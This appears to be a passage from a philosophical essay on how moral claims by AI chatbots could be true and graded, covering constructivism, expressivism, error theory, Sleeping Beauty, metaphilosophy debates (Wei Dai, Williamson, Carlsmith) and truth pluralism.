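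Constructivists say the right procedure makes moral claims true. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Residents could reasonably reject a principle that let companies conceal poison in their water, so the chatbot's reply is true. Anyone who overlooked the residents' objections could be wrong about this. But if "reasonably" already means "with good moral reason", the procedure assumes some of what it was meant to determine. If it doesn't, constructivists have to choose among procedures that may give different verdicts.

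Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practices to new questions, for example whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People might still want an AI to extend those practices in a particular way simply because that way is theirs. The AI's answer could then be faithful to one group's way of reasoning but not another's, with no further fact about which group reasons correctly.

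According to expressivists, a person who says "That was wrong" is voicing disapproval. A chatbot that says the same may have no disapproval to voice, so perhaps its reply expresses an attitude only when a user adopts it. Peter Geach objected to expressivism that someone can assert "If hiding the results was wrong, then ordering an employee to hide them was wrong" without disapproving of anything. Together with "Hiding the results was wrong", this sentence implies that ordering the employee to hide them was wrong. An expressivist who denies that these sentences are true or false can't say that the inference preserves truth. Simon Blackburn proposed that anyone who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion has attitudes that clash. Expressivists could also follow Horwich's advice and call moral sentences true in the deflationist's undemanding sense.

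J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, argued in 1977 that moral claims imply that some demands bind people regardless of what they want, and that no such demands exist. On this view, the chatbot's reply is false. "That was morally permissible" is also false if it implies that a moral law allows the act, so a grader could mark both answers wrong. Critics object that people who ignore good evidence also seem to be doing something they shouldn't, regardless of what they want. If Mackie's argument also rules out that kind of demand, nobody would have to believe his conclusion, however strong his evidence.

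Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, discusses how an AI might find moral answers in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. He argues that if moral facts are facts about what people would value under ideal conditions, they should be easier for an AI to discover, because what people would value is verifiable. That conclusion is premature, because nobody can put humanity under ideal conditions and observe the result. His stronger point is that no such test could show that moral facts depend on idealised attitudes in the first place. Anyone who claims to know that they do must accept that some things can be known without such a test.

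Forethought also interviewed Adelstein about whether people should tell AIs to do what is objectively good or what humans would want on reflection. He leans towards the first and expects the two to converge. If they did, a realist and a constructivist who judges by what humans would want on reflection would give every moral output the same grade. But convergence needs an argument, because someone who starts by caring only about her own family might reflect carefully for years and end up with a more consistent version of the same view.

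### Sleeping Beauty and metaphilosophy

A sound philosophical argument needs true premises as well as valid steps, and many philosophical premises have no agreed test. A well-known example is the Sleeping Beauty puzzle about probability. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, in which case they erase her memory of the first waking before the second. Some philosophers say that when she wakes, she should assign heads a probability of a half, and others say a third.

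The Brier score doesn't settle this, because the best answer depends on how often she is scored. Let p be the probability of heads that she announces each time she wakes. If she is scored at every waking, her expected total is ½(1 − p)² + ½ × 2p², which is lowest when p is a third. If she is scored once per toss, her expected score is ½(1 − p)² + ½p², which is lowest when p is a half. Both calculations are correct, but the dispute is now about whether her accuracy on each waking or on each toss matters, and further tosses can't resolve that. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that the right probability is a third.

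Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, worries that nobody can explain well how to tell right answers from wrong ones on such questions. His *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can settle any debate after perhaps a few rounds of finding and repairing flaws. In philosophy, perhaps no fixed number of rounds is enough. He compares philosophy to a computer that can revise what it has already printed. The computer solves a problem if it eventually prints the right answer and stops revising, but an observer never knows whether another revision is coming.

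The comparison assumes there is a right answer. His worry is mainly about method, and it could be justified even if every philosophical question had a judgement-independent answer. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) made the more radical suggestion that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Wei Dai replied that this was definitely possible and that he wished more people would study it.

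The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson rejects the contrast between philosophy and other subjects. He considers philosophy a science, like mathematics, that differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. In his view, an epistemologist studies knowledge itself, much as an ornithologist studies birds, so a philosophical theory is correct if it is true of its subject. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) concludes that, if he is right, AIs able to do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too, but it tentatively sides with Wei Dai. A commenter who also sides with Dai points out that mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, a mathematical account of ideal prediction that initially gives simpler hypotheses more weight. The commenter adds that these are imperfect, but philosophy has nothing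 comparable.

According to *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025), Williamson favors precision over profundity, formal models that make testable predictions, and respect for the findings of other disciplines as standards for good philosophy. Both sides of the Sleeping Beauty dispute can meet the first two, as the two calculations show. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* aims to define philosophy in a way that would let people judge whether an attempt at it had succeeded. Such definitions would help graders, but a philosopher could dispute them as easily as any other philosophical claim.

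Carlsmith suggests aiming for "human-like" philosophy, meaning the kind humans would endorse on reflection. This gives an AI a target even if no method is objectively correct. He concedes that such philosophy may be unusually hard to evaluate. People can test forecasting skill by grading short-range predictions, but in philosophy they can observe only that a consensus has formed, which doesn't show that the consensus is right. In a reply to Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai objected that human philosophers disagree so much that many of them must be wrong. Developers would have to impose one tradition on everybody or reproduce the whole range, mistakes included, and he finds neither option attractive.

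### Testing philosophers on known answers

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, putting the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. His main reason is that people already know many things they can't verify, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false memories already in place. Evolution didn't select for philosophical knowledge, so he thinks this knowledge may have come with general intelligence, and might do so in machines.

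The most promising method, in his view, comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, for instance by giving different weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the AIs on verifiable questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then trust the most successful ones on questions whose answers nobody can verify.

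Two AIs could do equally well on every verifiable question and still disagree about the rest. For example, they might be equally good at forecasting and proving theorems but disagree about whether the suffering of pigs matters as much as that of humans. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that success in ethics may require starting with the right intuitions as well as reasoning well.

In the discussion that Forethought published below his post, he agreed that developers should also test the AIs on philosophical cases where people are confident of the answer. This would catch some failures, since an AI that saw nothing wrong with torturing people for fun would be a poor guide to the ethics of pig experiments. But another participant pointed out that somebody has to label the answers as right, and that choosing how to do so is itself a philosophical problem. This participant recommended checking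 whether the AIs' principles of reasoning are plausible in their own right, as well as whether they match the labels.

Wei Dai raised a related difficulty in 2019, when a commenter proposed checking models of philosophy against human reasoning that the models hadn't seen. He replied that the models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had thought of yet, and so nobody would know to test for. Scoring an AI against a set of agreed answers would miss the same failures. It would also favour today's opinions, so an AI that rejected a common moral error would lose marks.

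Bentham's Bulldog's other proposal is for human philosophers to grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning and use the grades to train better ones, which would then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people being better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it, and one commenter saw no reason to believe that they are. Small errors could also build up. If each generation had an independent 95% chance of choosing graders that really were better, the chance of ten good choices in a row would be only about 60%. In the interview with Adelstein, Forethought's Fin Moorhouse also doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

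Bentham's Bulldog would count agreement among AIs trained in different ways as evidence that they were tracking the truth. But AIs that learned from the same human texts could share the same mistakes. Even independent agreement wouldn't show whether realism or constructivism is right, because realists and constructivists can both expect careful reasoners to agree. If AIs accepted the same facts but kept disagreeing about a question, and nobody could find a mistake in either side's reasoning, that would give some support to the view that the question has no single answer. A realist could still say that one side had started from false premises.

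### More than one way to be true

Pluralists about truth propose that different subjects have different standards. In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Crispin Wright argued that any property can count as truth if it satisfies certain basic principles, such as that to assert a claim is to present it as true. For some subjects that property might be superassertibility, or having a justification that would survive all further scrutiny. "The sample contains lead" might then be true because it corresponds to the facts, and "Hiding the results was wrong" because it is superassertible. Michael Lynch's *Truth as One and Many* (2009) developed the related view that truth is a role different properties can fill.

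The standard objection concerns inferences that mix subjects:

1. Hiding dangerous test results from residents is wrong.
2. The company hid dangerous test results from residents.
3. So the company did something wrong.

The inference is valid, so it should preserve truth. But if the first premise is true by being superassertible and the second by corresponding to the facts, it isn't obvious what the inference preserves. If the pluralist says that both premises also share a general property of truth, a critic will ask why the specific ones are needed.

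Lynch can reply that the inference preserves the truth role. Spain's king and France's president are both heads of state, although one inherited the position and the other won an election. A rule that applies to all heads of state applies to both, but explaining how each came to hold the office still requires facts about inheritance and elections. Likewise, a valid inference takes us from claims that fill the truth role to another claim that fills it, and the more specific properties explain how each claim does so. The definition of validity in terms of C(o) fits this reply because it doesn't mention what makes each claim true.

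A deflationist will say that this concedes too much. If lead and wrongness are different sorts of thing, that could explain why chemists and moral philosophers need different methods, without any difference in what "true" means or what truth is. To reply, the pluralist needs cases in which the kind of truth itself explains something. A possible case is the contrast between ice and jokes. A flaw in last winter's ice could have escaped every possible inquiry, but it seems absurd that a joke could be funny if no suitable listener would ever be amused. The deflationist can explain this too, by saying that being funny consists in being able to amuse people, while being flawed doesn't consist in being discoverable.

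Pluralism would gain support from a subject whose claims were plainly true or false, but where no account of the subject matter could explain why truth never went beyond what people could justify. Outputs that don't belong to any one subject count against it. For example, a chatbot that calls a company's treatment of residents cruel is both describing the treatment and condemning it. A pluralist could try to divide this into a claim about suffering, which is true if it corresponds to the facts, and a separate moral claim. Many philosophers doubt that "cruel" can be divided this way, because someone who didn't share the moral outlook behind the word might not be able to tell which new cases it applied to.
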